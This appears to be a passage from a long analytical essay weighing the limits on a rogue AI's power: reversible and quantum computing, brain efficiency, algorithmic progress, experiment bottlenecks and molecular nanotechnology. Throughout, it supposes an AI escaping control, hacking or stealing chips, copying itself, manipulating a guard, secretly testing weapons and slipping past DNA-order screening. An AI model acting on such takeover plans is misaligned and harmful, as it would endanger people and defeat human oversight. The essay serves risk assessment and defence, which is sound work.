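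(RC / t) × CV^2

so doubling the time halves the heat. As Quanta Magazine (2025) explains, this suits AI, because many slow chips can share the work. If each chip ran ten times slower, it would release about a tenth of the heat per operation, but its owner would need ten times as many chips to do the same work in the same time. An AI that was short of chips and not of electricity would gain nothing from the exchange.

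Engineers have been trying to build such chips for decades. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen programmes that made adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to anything complex enough to sell. He thinks the main obstacle was the inductor, the component that stores the recycled energy, because ordinary inductors lose too much of it. He proposes using a superconducting inductor, which has to be kept very cold. One layer of it might be enough for the small chips that control quantum computers. Converting NVIDIA's B200, the generation before Rubin, would require hundreds of layers.

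The most advanced demonstration so far comes from Vaire Computing, a London start-up. In May, Kahn (2025) reported the company's claim that early tests of its components pointed to halving the electricity needed for many computations, though nobody had verified this independently. In August 2025 the company tested a complete chip, Ice River. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* puts the saving at around 30 per cent compared with a regular chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for an adding circuit, which is consistent with that figure because it implies a saving of about 29 per cent. A simple array of capacitors reached 1.77, a saving of 44 per cent.

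This is progress, since earlier chips did not combine reversible logic with an energy-recycling supply on the chip itself. But a 30 per cent saving on an adder is still very far from a thousandfold saving on an AI processor. In eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*, Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley says that the logic was deliberately simple and unoptimised, and that the second chip will aim for competitive performance. Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's chips as proof of concept in April 2026. Design tools are also at an early stage. *RENESIS* (2026) presents software that converts ordinary circuits into reversible ones and checks whether the energy recovered outweighs the overhead of the extra wires and of running steps backwards.

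### Quantum computers

Quantum computers give enormous speedups on a few kinds of problem and modest ones on many others. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum method for factoring large numbers whose running time grows roughly as the cube of the number of digits. The running time of the best known method for ordinary computers grows faster than any fixed power of the number of digits, although nobody has proved that a better method doesn't exist. Much of the internet's encryption relies on factoring being hard, so an AI with a large enough quantum computer could break it. But people have foreseen this route, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published replacement methods in 2024.

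Quantum computers should also be able to simulate some molecules and materials far faster than any known method on an ordinary computer. This may matter more to the argument from unknown unknowns than breaking codes does, because an AI could use such simulations to learn chemistry that people don't know.

Quantum computers offer a much smaller speedup for unstructured search, in which a wrong answer gives no clue to the right one. With N possibilities, an ordinary computer checks N/2 on average. A quantum method that Lov Grover published in 1996 needs about (π/4)√N steps. For a trillion possibilities, that is about 785,000 steps instead of 500 billion.

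Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved that no quantum computer can do fundamentally better. A computer that makes T checks can spread each check over many possibilities at once, but the weights within one check add up to 1, so the weights in all the checks add up to T. At least one of the N possibilities therefore receives a total weight of T/N or less. Whether that possibility is the right answer can change the computer's final state by at most about 2√(T × T/N), which is 2T/√N. If T is much smaller than √N, the change is too small to detect reliably.

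Even the square-root speedup can disappear in practice. If each quantum step took a million times as long as an ordinary check, Grover's method would be slower for any search of fewer than about 2.5 trillion possibilities. A quantum computer therefore wouldn't let an AI check every possible plan for defeating humanity. But most practical problems have structure, and the proof doesn't rule out larger speedups for those.

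### Comparison with the brain

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which shows that physics permits thinking on very little power. Its efficiency depends on how much computing it does. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimated that, given the right software, between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second would probably be enough to match the brain, and that 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough.

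If the brain performs between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second on 20 watts, it performs between 5 × 10^11 and 5 × 10^15 operations per joule. Rubin performs about 1.4 × 10^13 4-bit operations per joule, including the energy used by the site's other equipment. The brain could therefore be anywhere from 28 times less efficient than Rubin to 360 times more efficient. At 10^15 operations per second, it would be about 3.6 times more efficient. The comparison is loose because neurons don't perform 4-bit arithmetic, but it doesn't clearly show that the brain is much more efficient.

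Yudkowsky claimed in 2021 that the brain is about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience on LessWrong, thinks this is badly wrong. In his view, a synapse, the junction between two neurons, multiplies and adds analogue signals, which takes far more energy than flipping one bit. Sending signals takes even more energy than the logic, as it does in chips. Taking this energy into account, he concludes that the brain is close to the efficiency limit for any computer that erases information.

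Cannell uses this against one scenario from Yudkowsky, in which an AI slightly cleverer than people redesigns itself within days to be vastly cleverer, without using an unrealistic amount of power. If an AI needed ten processors and 10 kilowatts to match one person, and the equivalent of 10 billion people to overwhelm humanity, it would need 100 billion processors and 100 terawatts, nearly thirty times the world's average electricity use. If hardware could become a million times more efficient, 100 megawatts would be enough. Cannell thinks the scenario requires an efficiency gain of about that size, and that no such gain is available.

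Many readers replied that an AI doesn't have to be efficient, because humanity uses far more energy than human brains need and an AI could build a brain the size of a factory. Cannell answered that the AI would already be the size of a factory, and that buying, renting or hacking even ten times as many processors would be too slow for the scenario he was criticising. Both points seem right. On his own figures, a 100-megawatt site could run the equivalent of 10,000 people, which is far short of 10 billion but might be plenty for a patient AI that people let expand.

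Others doubted that the brain is as good as physics allows, even if its cells are, because evolution had to fit it through a birth canal and build it from living tissue. One commenter noted that nerve signals travel at up to about 200 metres per second, compared with about 200 million in optical fibre. A message could cross a kilometre of fibre in 5 microseconds, about a hundredth of the time a fast nerve signal takes to cross a brain. Cannell accepts that brains are slow, but thinks this is efficient given their energy budget.

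He also argued that chip-makers are running out of improvements while the brain is still ahead, which would be surprising if the brain were a million times from the limit. A reader objected that chip-makers have no particular reason to stop near a physical limit, and might stop much earlier because the next factory costs too much. This is a good objection, and it means that the end of affordable progress in chips would be weak evidence of what physics permits.

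If Cannell is right about the brain, he has a strong argument against a sudden millionfold gain in conventional hardware, but a weak one against the danger from AI in general. Cannell himself put the chance of doom at perhaps 5 to 10 per cent, and expected that if AI did end humanity, it would probably do so by gradually out-competing people economically.

### Factories, materials and time

An AI could design a better chip without anyone noticing, but somebody would still have to manufacture it. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a new factory costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build. Progress also tends to come later than planned. According to *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, the industry had postponed one miniaturisation target on its roadmap, wires and gaps 8 nanometres wide, from 2028 to 2033.

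Improving one part of chip production may not help much, because the shortage may be somewhere else. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* names advanced packaging (joining chips and memory into one unit) and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025, not the processor chips themselves. An AI that invented a much better processor that year would still have had to wait for memory. Electricity can also cause delays. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that new power stations need to be planned three to five years ahead.

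The quickest improvement would probably be a more specialised chip that existing factories could make. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 uses about ten times as many transistors as the theoretical minimum for its main kind of multiplication, so a more specialised design might eliminate some of that excess. The AI would still have to place a large order, wait months for the chips and install them somewhere with power and cooling. Vaire, founded in 2021, took about four years to get from its first work to a test chip containing simple adders.

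Total computing power is already growing fast by ordinary means. The combined power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate it would grow a hundredfold in five years, mostly through sales, construction and power contracts that outsiders can track. An AI might one day use much of this hardware, but people would have foreseen that the hardware would exist.

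A government could hide some work on new chips, and people might see a new factory without understanding what its chips could do. But keeping the work secret would require thousands of workers and suppliers to cooperate for years. Molecular manufacturing could let an AI build computers without them. Otherwise, to get a large speedup within days, an AI would have to take over existing chips or find better algorithms to run on them.

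## Faster computing through software, and what speed buys

A better algorithm can get more useful work out of the same chip. An AI wouldn't need a factory to get this speedup, and within hours it could copy the new program to every machine it controlled.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company with limited access to the best chips, has shown that software can greatly reduce the computing needed to train a model. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the final training run for DeepSeek's V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours. Meta used 30.84 million hours, about eleven times as many, on more powerful chips to train Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek achieved most of this reduction by changing the design of the network and doing some of the arithmetic less precisely.

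### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic efficiency improves when the same result takes less computation. If a company needed 10^24 operations last year to train a model that passes a given test, and needs 10^23 this year, its algorithms have become ten times more efficient. Researchers have estimated the average yearly gain from records of past models, and their estimates vary widely.

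*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months. At that rate, efficiency multiplies by about 2.8 each year (2^(12/8)).

Most tests of AI are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly full marks. To compare models over a longer period, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability. They assume that

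C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations used to train it, k is how strongly capability depends on computation, and b is the quality of the method. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the computation needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The weak point is k, which could be estimated from only three families of Meta's Llama models. One family alone gives a 4-fold gain per year, and another gives a 20-fold gain.

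The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) measured how quickly developers catch up with abilities that another developer's model already has. For each of several test-score levels, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks how the least computation anyone had used to reach that level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median reduction across levels was 16-fold a year, and the weighted average was about 60-fold.

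In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a researcher who worked on the first two estimates reviews the whole literature and guesses that the gain is tenfold per year. The last column of the table shows how long each rate would take to produce a thousandfold gain.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.8 times | 1.5 to 64 | 6.6 years |
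| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 times | 1 to 50 | 3.9 years |
| Epoch AI's review | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 3 years |
| MIRI's overall expectation | 20 times | 2 to 200 | 2.3 years |

The estimates differ partly because catching up with the best models is easier than improving on them. Once a capable model exists, other developers can train smaller ones on its answers, a technique called distillation. One early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's ability with 3 per cent of the training computation. But somebody had to train the original first, so the speed at which others catch up doesn't show how fast the best models are improving. The 2024 estimate also leaves out the later stages of training, which have become much more important since 2023.

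MIRI's figure is the least stable. Its separate levels gave gains from 2 times a year to about 30,000, and a reader of the full post objected that such erratic results made the method unreliable. The reader suspected that two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. When the author removed both, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell to 44, and the reader withdrew that part of the criticism. The general objection still seems fair, so it is safer to conclude that catch-up gains exceed 3 times a year than to rely on 16 or 60.

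Better data may explain much of the improvement. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, compares GPT-2, which cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019, with a recent program called nanochat that matches it on one set of tests for $73. He suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the program to the chips, and 8 from better training text. The breakdown is a guess, and Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models. If it is roughly right, an AI that made itself run more efficiently on its existing chips would soon reach a limit, since it can't use more than 100 per cent of a chip.

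These figures are all for training. The cost of running a finished model would matter more to a rogue AI trying to run more copies of itself. Byrnes cites an estimate that this cost has fallen by a factor of about 3 each year, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, and attributes most of the fall to distillation.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The 2024 estimate implies a total improvement of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions responsible. They took a small modern language model, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed. Most of the improvements reduced computation by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

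Much of the missing gain seems to come from developers' switch, beginning around 2017, from an older kind of network, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer was 7.9 times more efficient than the LSTM at reaching a modest level of performance and 29 times more efficient at reaching a better one. Extending the trend to the amounts of computation used for training in 2023 gives a factor of 352. Developers also learned to divide computation better between larger networks and more data, which adds a further factor of 3.7.

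The researchers can explain a total gain of about 3,360-fold, and these two changes make up 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. For a model trained with 10^16 operations, a tiny amount today, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

This makes a yearly rate of progress hard to interpret. Suppose a company trains the same kind of transformer every year and only increases the computation. Its algorithms will seem to improve by about 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with computation, but they won't improve at all when compared with an ordinary transformer.

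Gundlach and colleagues' large figures depend on a long extrapolation. Their LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, and 2023 compute budgets were over 100,000 times larger, so a small error in the slope would greatly change the estimates. The experiments are still good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, at least over the range they covered.

An AI that escaped with a few stolen chips would therefore benefit much less from known algorithms than the headline rates suggest. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the same finding can make future surprises more likely. If some algorithms are useful only above a certain scale, each increase in computing power may make new ones useful, and past experience is a poor guide to what they will do. A method could even perform badly in every small test but very well in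 a large one, and nobody would notice until someone with enough chips tried it.

### Could one discovery bring a thousandfold gain?

Even a thousandfold gain gives people some warning if it follows a steady trend, and the AIs defending them improve as well. But if a single AI found the whole gain in a week and kept it secret, it could run a thousand times as many copies on its existing chips before anyone else knew.

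The transformer is the largest known jump in the efficiency of language models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it made computation about 77 times more efficient at the scale of 2017. The gain reached several hundred times only as companies spent more on computation. So the record contains no thousandfold jump at the moment of discovery, though it covers little more than a decade and one family of methods.

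Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work more like a brain, expects a jump at least that large. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that the human brain has a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that today's language models lack ("foom" is slang for an AI's very sudden rise to superintelligence). His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as roughly one learning algorithm repeated about 100 million times. Its design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and it didn't evolve for science or engineering, yet people use it for both. He concludes that there is a compact, very general learning method that researchers haven't found yet.

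Byrnes guesses that this method could train a human-level AI from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation used for language models in 2022. He also thinks that once the method did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of further research, probably done in less than two years. Tens of thousands of groups could then build one, and governments that monitored large data centres would miss most of them.

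The brain shows that general learning is possible, but it supports the thousandfold figure only if it does relatively little computing. At Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10^15 operations per second, a brain performs about 6 × 10^23 operations in its first 20 years. Training Google's PaLM, one of the largest language models of 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24, or about four times as many. For PaLM to have used a thousand times as many as the brain, the brain would have to perform about 4 × 10^12 operations per second, which is below the bottom of Carlsmith's range. The comparison with today's models is more favourable to Byrnes, since a training run of 10^26 operations uses about 160 times as many as the brain does in 20 years at the middle estimate.

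The most obvious objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable method by now. Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely appear long after they first became possible, but offers exceptions such as wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. Far fewer clever people probably worked on suitcases than work on AI. His better reply is that neuroscientists have studied the cortex for decades and still don't agree how it works, so there is something important left to discover.

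Ryan Greenblatt objects that before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would get a weaker, inefficient version of the new method to work on a huge cluster, probably combined with existing language models. He expects this to happen more than a year earlier, and expects the inefficient version to automate large parts of AI research, so people would have warning of the more efficient method.

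Byrnes answers that a slow transition needs a bottleneck that lets the method do impressive work but stops it from becoming superintelligent even after hundreds of person-years of effort, and he can't think of one. He also finds some support in the history of language models, where he thinks better learning algorithms, apart from the transformer itself, have added only about a factor of ten since 2018. He thinks this is because researchers get close to the best version of a method soon after they start using it, and that they would do so again with a new one.

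Much of this disagreement depends on whether a half-working version would already be worth running. The transformer was useful for translation almost immediately, and developers then spent years making it more capable, which fits Greenblatt's account. A learner that starts from nothing, as AlphaZero did at chess, might have no practical use until it was nearly as good as a person. Its developers could still notice it improving before then, as AlphaZero's developers did.

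AIs might also produce a jump by doing the research themselves. Epoch AI's review describes a common model in which each doubling of all the research done so far multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. If r is greater than 1, AIs that improve their own software keep speeding up even with a fixed number of chips. If r is less than 1, each improvement helps less than the last, and the process slows down. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Faster measured progress implies a higher r, but if much of that progress came from larger training runs, research contributed less and r is lower. The reviewer thinks a shortage of computing power would probably prevent an explosion, but still gives about a 15 per cent chance of a 100,000-fold software gain in one year once AI can automate the research.

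### Proven limits and newly found algorithms

Mathematicians have proved that some problems can't be solved much faster than they already are. One example is sorting n items by comparing them two at a time. The items could be in any of n! orders, and each comparison has two possible results, so t comparisons can distinguish at most 2^t orders. Sorting therefore takes at least log2(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which is about 18.5 million for a million items. Merge sort, a method from the 1940s, needs at most 19 million, so even a superintelligence could reduce the worst-case number by only about 2 per cent.

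It could avoid the comparisons, though. If the items are exam marks from 0 to 100, a program can count how many papers got each mark and write out the list in order without comparing any two marks. Like the rule that chemistry can't make gold, the limit applies to only one method.

Matrix multiplication matters more for AI because neural networks spend most of their computation on it. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the method taught in schools uses n^3 multiplications for two n-by-n grids. Any method needs at least n^2, roughly because the answer contains n^2 numbers. Nobody knows how close to that minimum an algorithm can get.

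In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and mathematicians soon proved that 6 is impossible. Applying his method twice gives the product of two 4-by-4 matrices in 49 multiplications. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write programs and automatic tests pick out the best, had found a way to do it in 48. AlphaEvolve's method used complex numbers, and other researchers soon found a 48-multiplication method without them.

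These small savings multiply because a program can divide a large matrix into blocks, divide those into smaller blocks, and use the same trick at every level. A matrix with 16,384 rows allows seven levels of 4-by-4 blocks.

| Method | Multiplications for 16,384 rows, as a share of the school method |
|---|---|
| School method | 1 |
| Strassen (1969) | (49/64)^7, or about 1/6.5 |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | (48/64)^7, or about 1/7.5 |
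| Minimum that any method needs | 1/16,384 or more |

Other known methods come much closer to the minimum in theory, but they would save time only on matrices too large for any real computer. The table also omits additions and data movement, which cancel much of the saving in practice.

AI systems have kept finding better algorithms. Also in May 2025, Dmitry Rybin and colleagues used machine learning to find a way to multiply a matrix by its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped) with about 5 per cent fewer operations. In November 2025, a group that included the mathematician Terence Tao reported trying AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on most of them and improved on it in several. DeepMind also used AlphaEvolve to make an important part of the software for its Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut their training time by 1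 per cent.

Gains of a few per cent are far from a thousandfold, but expert programmers have already spent decades improving these operations, which probably leaves less room for improvement than in most software. The lower bounds don't rule out a large speedup either, because they only limit how fast a computer can multiply given matrices, and a different kind of AI might need far fewer multiplications. Nobody has proved a useful lower bound on the computation needed to design a weapon or run a company, and it's hard to see how anyone could state such a problem precisely enough to try.

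### Faster thought, more copies or better thought

An AI with a thousandfold speedup could think faster, run more copies of itself or run a larger and more capable model. Each of these uses computing power, so the AI couldn't get the full thousandfold gain in all three at once.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that machines could think at least 10,000 times faster than people on existing hardware. If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their book, explains the figure. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. If it takes 1,000 transistor steps in a row to do the work of one nerve signal, the ratio is

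10^9 / (100 × 1,000) = 10,000

At that speed, an AI could do 27 years of thinking in a day. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as something physics allows, and as a claim about physics it is reasonable. They consider 1,000 steps a generous allowance.

But the calculation assumes a circuit built specially for one mind. Nobody has built one, so the phrase "existing hardware" is misleading for anything beyond the transistors. A present-day AI chip has to fetch a network's stored numbers from memory at every step. An NVIDIA H100 has 80 billion bytes of memory and can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so a network that fills the memory can run only about 42 steps a second for a single train of thought. Spreading the network over many chips can make it faster, but the transistors' switching speed is still a poor guide to how fast the whole machine thinks.

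Extra copies are easier to get than extra speed, because copies can work separately. Karnofsky's estimate of 300 million copies running for a year would become 300 billion if each needed a thousandth of the computation. Copies are most useful for work that an AI can divide up, such as searching millions of programs for security flaws. They help less when each step depends on the one before.

Faster thinking and extra copies also don't guarantee better ideas. A thousand beginners with a year to discuss each move would still probably lose to a chess grandmaster, because they wouldn't know which positions were good. Better thinking matters most for the argument from unknown unknowns. A superintelligence with a new understanding of biology could find plans that people wouldn't recognise as workable, whereas a million ordinary researchers working quickly might mostly find things that people would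 have found later. Centuries of ordinary research can also produce plans that people at the start wouldn't have recognised as workable, as happened with the air conditioner.

### When thinking is only part of the work

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

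1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the trip takes 1 hour 12 minutes and is only 2.5 times faster.

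The same formula applies to a research project. Suppose it would take people ten years, and thinking becomes 10,000 times faster while everything else stays the same.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Overall speedup | Time for a ten-year project |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 5 years |
| 90% | 10 times | 1 year |
| 99% | 99 times | 37 days |
| 99.9% | 909 times | 4 days |

The exact speed of thought hardly matters in the upper rows. If 90 per cent of the project is thinking, a hundredfold increase in thinking speed makes the project 9.2 times faster, and a 10,000-fold increase makes it only about 10 times faster. A fast AI should therefore still worry someone who doubts the 10,000-times claim. Even if the claim is right, one still needs to know how much of the work is waiting for experiments.

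### Whether experiments would hold a superintelligence back

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI would sometimes have to wait for results, but expect this to slow it down much less than the shopping example suggests. A clever researcher can find the answer in old data, replace a slow test with a quick one, or run many tests at once and separate the results afterwards. An AI that couldn't tell which of ten theories was true might build a device that would work under any of them.

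In terms of Amdahl's law, they are saying that the part of a project that isn't thinking would shrink too. If a ten-year project is 90 per cent thinking, the rest takes a year. If the AI could avoid half the experiments and do the others five times faster, that year would become about five weeks, and the whole project would be 99 times faster instead of 10.

One of their examples is the Human Genome Project, which was planned to take 15 years but took 13, with most of the mapping done in the last two years using better equipment. This partly supports their argument, because people did notice the bottleneck and work on it. But they had already spent over a decade on the project, and the overall speedup was only 1.15 times. An AI would have to develop the better equipment much faster, and that would also require experiments.

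Their other main example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. Astronomers first tested it on new data in 1919, but it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers could have accepted it without waiting for new data. They may be right about Einstein, but physicists have also proposed many elegant theories that fitted the existing data and later failed. Planets are also unusually simple to reason about, whereas biologists studying a cell can seldom get far with a few known facts and an equation.

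Critics think the slow physical steps would take up most of the time. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* criticizes a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that robots could quickly cover the Nevada desert with factories. It objects that somebody would first have to expand production of every component and raw material, get plans approved and move everything to the site. This is a strong objection to forecasts of rapid industrial growth, but it is weaker against an AI that needs only a small laboratory and doesn't ask for approval.

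A commenter on LessWrong makes a related criticism of people who cite how quickly AlphaZero mastered chess. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself quickly and cheaply, and the rules determined exactly who had won. Most practical work offers neither advantage. The commenter doubts that an AI could develop technology capable of replacing human supply chains without at least a year of real-world experiments.

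Even research on AI involves a lot of waiting. Epoch AI's review quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. To find out which ones work, an AI would have to run large tests, which take up the same chips it needs for thinking.

Neither side has measured how much of the work needed for a takeover is thinking, and that share must depend on the plan. Hacking gives much faster feedback than growing cells, and a conversation falls somewhere in between. If a guard takes 30 seconds to reply, an AI running 10,000 times faster has the equivalent of three and a half days to plan its next message, but it learns nothing more about the guard until the reply arrives. One of the main questions about nanotechnology is whether molecular machines would need years of trial and error.

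An attacker can also skip some of the slowest experiments human researchers run. A drug company may spend years checking that a medicine is safe, whereas someone making a poison doesn't need to test for rare side effects. But an AI that expected only one chance would need to be confident that its weapon worked, and might have to test it in secret.

Defenders can use Amdahl's law too, by adding delays that faster thinking can't remove. If every DNA synthesis company held each order for two days to screen it, an experiment that needed 50 rounds of orders would take at least 100 days. An AI could reduce the number of rounds by putting hundreds of designs into one order, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, but an unusually large order would give screeners more to notice.

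## Nanotechnology that builds with atomic precision

How quickly an AI could build molecular machines depends largely on how much laboratory work it could replace with calculation. Evidence about this has to come from the right field, because "nanotechnology" can mean several very different things.

### Nanomaterials, engineered biology and molecular manufacturing

Ordinary nanomaterials have useful features a few nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. Many sunscreens contain tiny particles of titanium dioxide, for example, and some battery makers add carbon nanotubes to their electrodes. Factories make these materials in bulk, without controlling where each atom goes.

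Engineered biology alters living cells or builds with the kinds of molecules found in them. Companies have used modified bacteria to make human insulin since the early 1980s, and researchers can fold strands of DNA into boxes and other shapes.

Molecular manufacturing would use molecular machines to put atoms in chosen places, but nobody has built a system that can do this. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes the goal as a factory, perhaps small enough to fit on a desktop, that would build large objects with atomic precision from simple fuels such as propane.

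Such a factory would still need fuel, electricity and cooling. An AI that wanted to stop depending on human infrastructure might want a machine that could gather its own materials and energy and copy itself outdoors, which would be harder to build. A new nanoparticle sunscreen is no evidence that such a machine is possible, and a working desktop factory would be only partial evidence.

### Feynman's lecture

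In his 1959 lecture "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", the physicist Richard Feynman worked out how small things could be made without breaking any physical law. He estimated that all the books ever written held about 10^15 bits of information. At 100 atoms per bit, storing them would take 10^17 atoms, which would fit into a cube about an eighth of a millimetre wide. He knew that 100 atoms per bit was a cautious figure, because DNA uses only about 50.

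Feynman also suggested building mechanical hands that would make copies of themselves at a quarter of the size, which would then make still smaller ones. Ten rounds would shrink them by a factor of 4^10, or about a million. He saw nothing in the laws of physics to prevent people from arranging atoms one by one, but he expected problems as the parts got smaller. For example, very small parts cling to each other, so a nut taken off a tiny bolt wouldn't fall.

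### Drexler's calculations

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler analysed mechanosynthesis, in which a machine would hold a reactive molecule and press it against the exact spot where a bond should form.

Heat makes this difficult, because it keeps every part of the machine vibrating. If the arm holding the molecule has stiffness s, the tip typically strays from its target by

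σ = √(kT / s)

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. With a stiffness of 20 newtons per metre at room temperature, σ is about 0.014 nanometres, a tenth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. The chance that the tip strays as far as a distance x falls roughly as e^(−sx²/2kT). For a wrong site 0.12 nanometres away, that is about 8 × 10^−16. If the arm were 200 times more flexible, the typical error would be 0.2 nanometres and the tip would reach the wrong site about as easily as the right one. This is why Drexler wanted stiff parts made from materials like diamond.

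He concluded that each device could perform more than a million operations a second, with fewer than one error per 10^15 operations, and that a system could build a one-kilogram object, or double its own productive capacity, in under 10^4 seconds (less than three hours).

The speed comes from using many very small devices. A kilogram of carbon contains 5 × 10^25 atoms, so one device placing a million atoms a second would take over a trillion years to assemble a kilogram. But if a device contained 10 million atoms, it could place that many in 10 seconds. About 5 × 10^15 such devices could assemble the kilogram in 10^4 seconds, and together they would weigh about a gram.

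Low error rates matter because a machine that copies itself has so many parts. One that weighs 10^−15 kg, roughly as much as a bacterium, contains about 5 × 10^10 atoms. At an error rate of one in 10^15, only about one copy in 20,000 would contain any mistake, while at one in a billion, the average copy would contain 50.

Many of Drexler's designs were deliberately crude. He considered computers with sliding rods because he could analyse them more reliably than electronic ones. One of his gears had only about 3,500 atoms. In 1998, Robert Freitas used similar methods to sketch an artificial red blood cell. It would hold oxygen at 1,000 atmospheres inside a diamond or sapphire shell and deliver 236 times as much oxygen per unit volume as a natural cell. Calculations like these can show that a finished machine might work, but not that anyone could assemble it. The Nanofactory Collaboration,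 which Freitas founded with the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, calls *Nanosystems* a "preliminary case" and lists four technical capabilities still to be developed.

### Cells as an existence proof

Yudkowsky and Soares offer living things as the main evidence that such machines are possible. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe algae as solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that copy themselves. Many strains double in 10 to 20 hours, and one doubles in just over two hours. Algae also contain ribosomes, molecular machines that can follow genetic instructions to assemble almost any protein. Some of those proteins make other materials, such as the woody part of plants.

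Physics allows microscopic machines that copy themselves using sunlight and simple materials, because algae already do this. But algae are soft, work in water and contain only what cells can make. They are strong evidence that engineered biology could achieve a great deal, and much weaker evidence that a rigid machine could place atoms mechanically and copy itself in air.

Cells also make far more mistakes than Drexler's machines were supposed to. Freitas and Merkle (2004) report in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that ribosomes attach about one wrong building block in 2,000, so a protein made of 300 building blocks has an 86 per cent chance of being perfect. Cells copy DNA much more accurately, with about one error in a billion, but only by checking and repairing it. Life therefore shows that self-copying machines can tolerate errors in most of their parts if they protect their instructions,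 but not that anyone can get errors down to one in 10^15.

### What evolution may have missed

Yudkowsky and Soares think cells are only a lower bound, because evolution can't reach many good designs. It is slow, for one thing. According to a standard formula, a mutation with reproductive advantage s takes about

2 ln(N) / s

generations to spread through a population of N. For an advantage of 3 per cent and a population of 100,000, that is 768 generations. (For a population of a million, they give 2,763, but the formula gives 921. Their figure fits an advantage of 1 per cent.) Even such a helpful mutation has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading at all, since most disappear by luck while they are still rare.

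Evolution also has difficulty producing designs that need several changes at once. Suppose a useful structure requires five genes, and one animal in ten carries each. Only one animal in 100,000 would have all five, which is too few for natural selection to favour the combination. A nerve from the giraffe's brain to its throat runs down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and comes back up, a detour of several metres. A shorter route would require several changes together, none of them useful alone.

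Their third example is protein. A protein folds into shape mostly through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. They argue that life uses such weak materials because a small change to a protein often produces something that still works, which makes proteins easy to evolve. An engineer could choose stronger materials.

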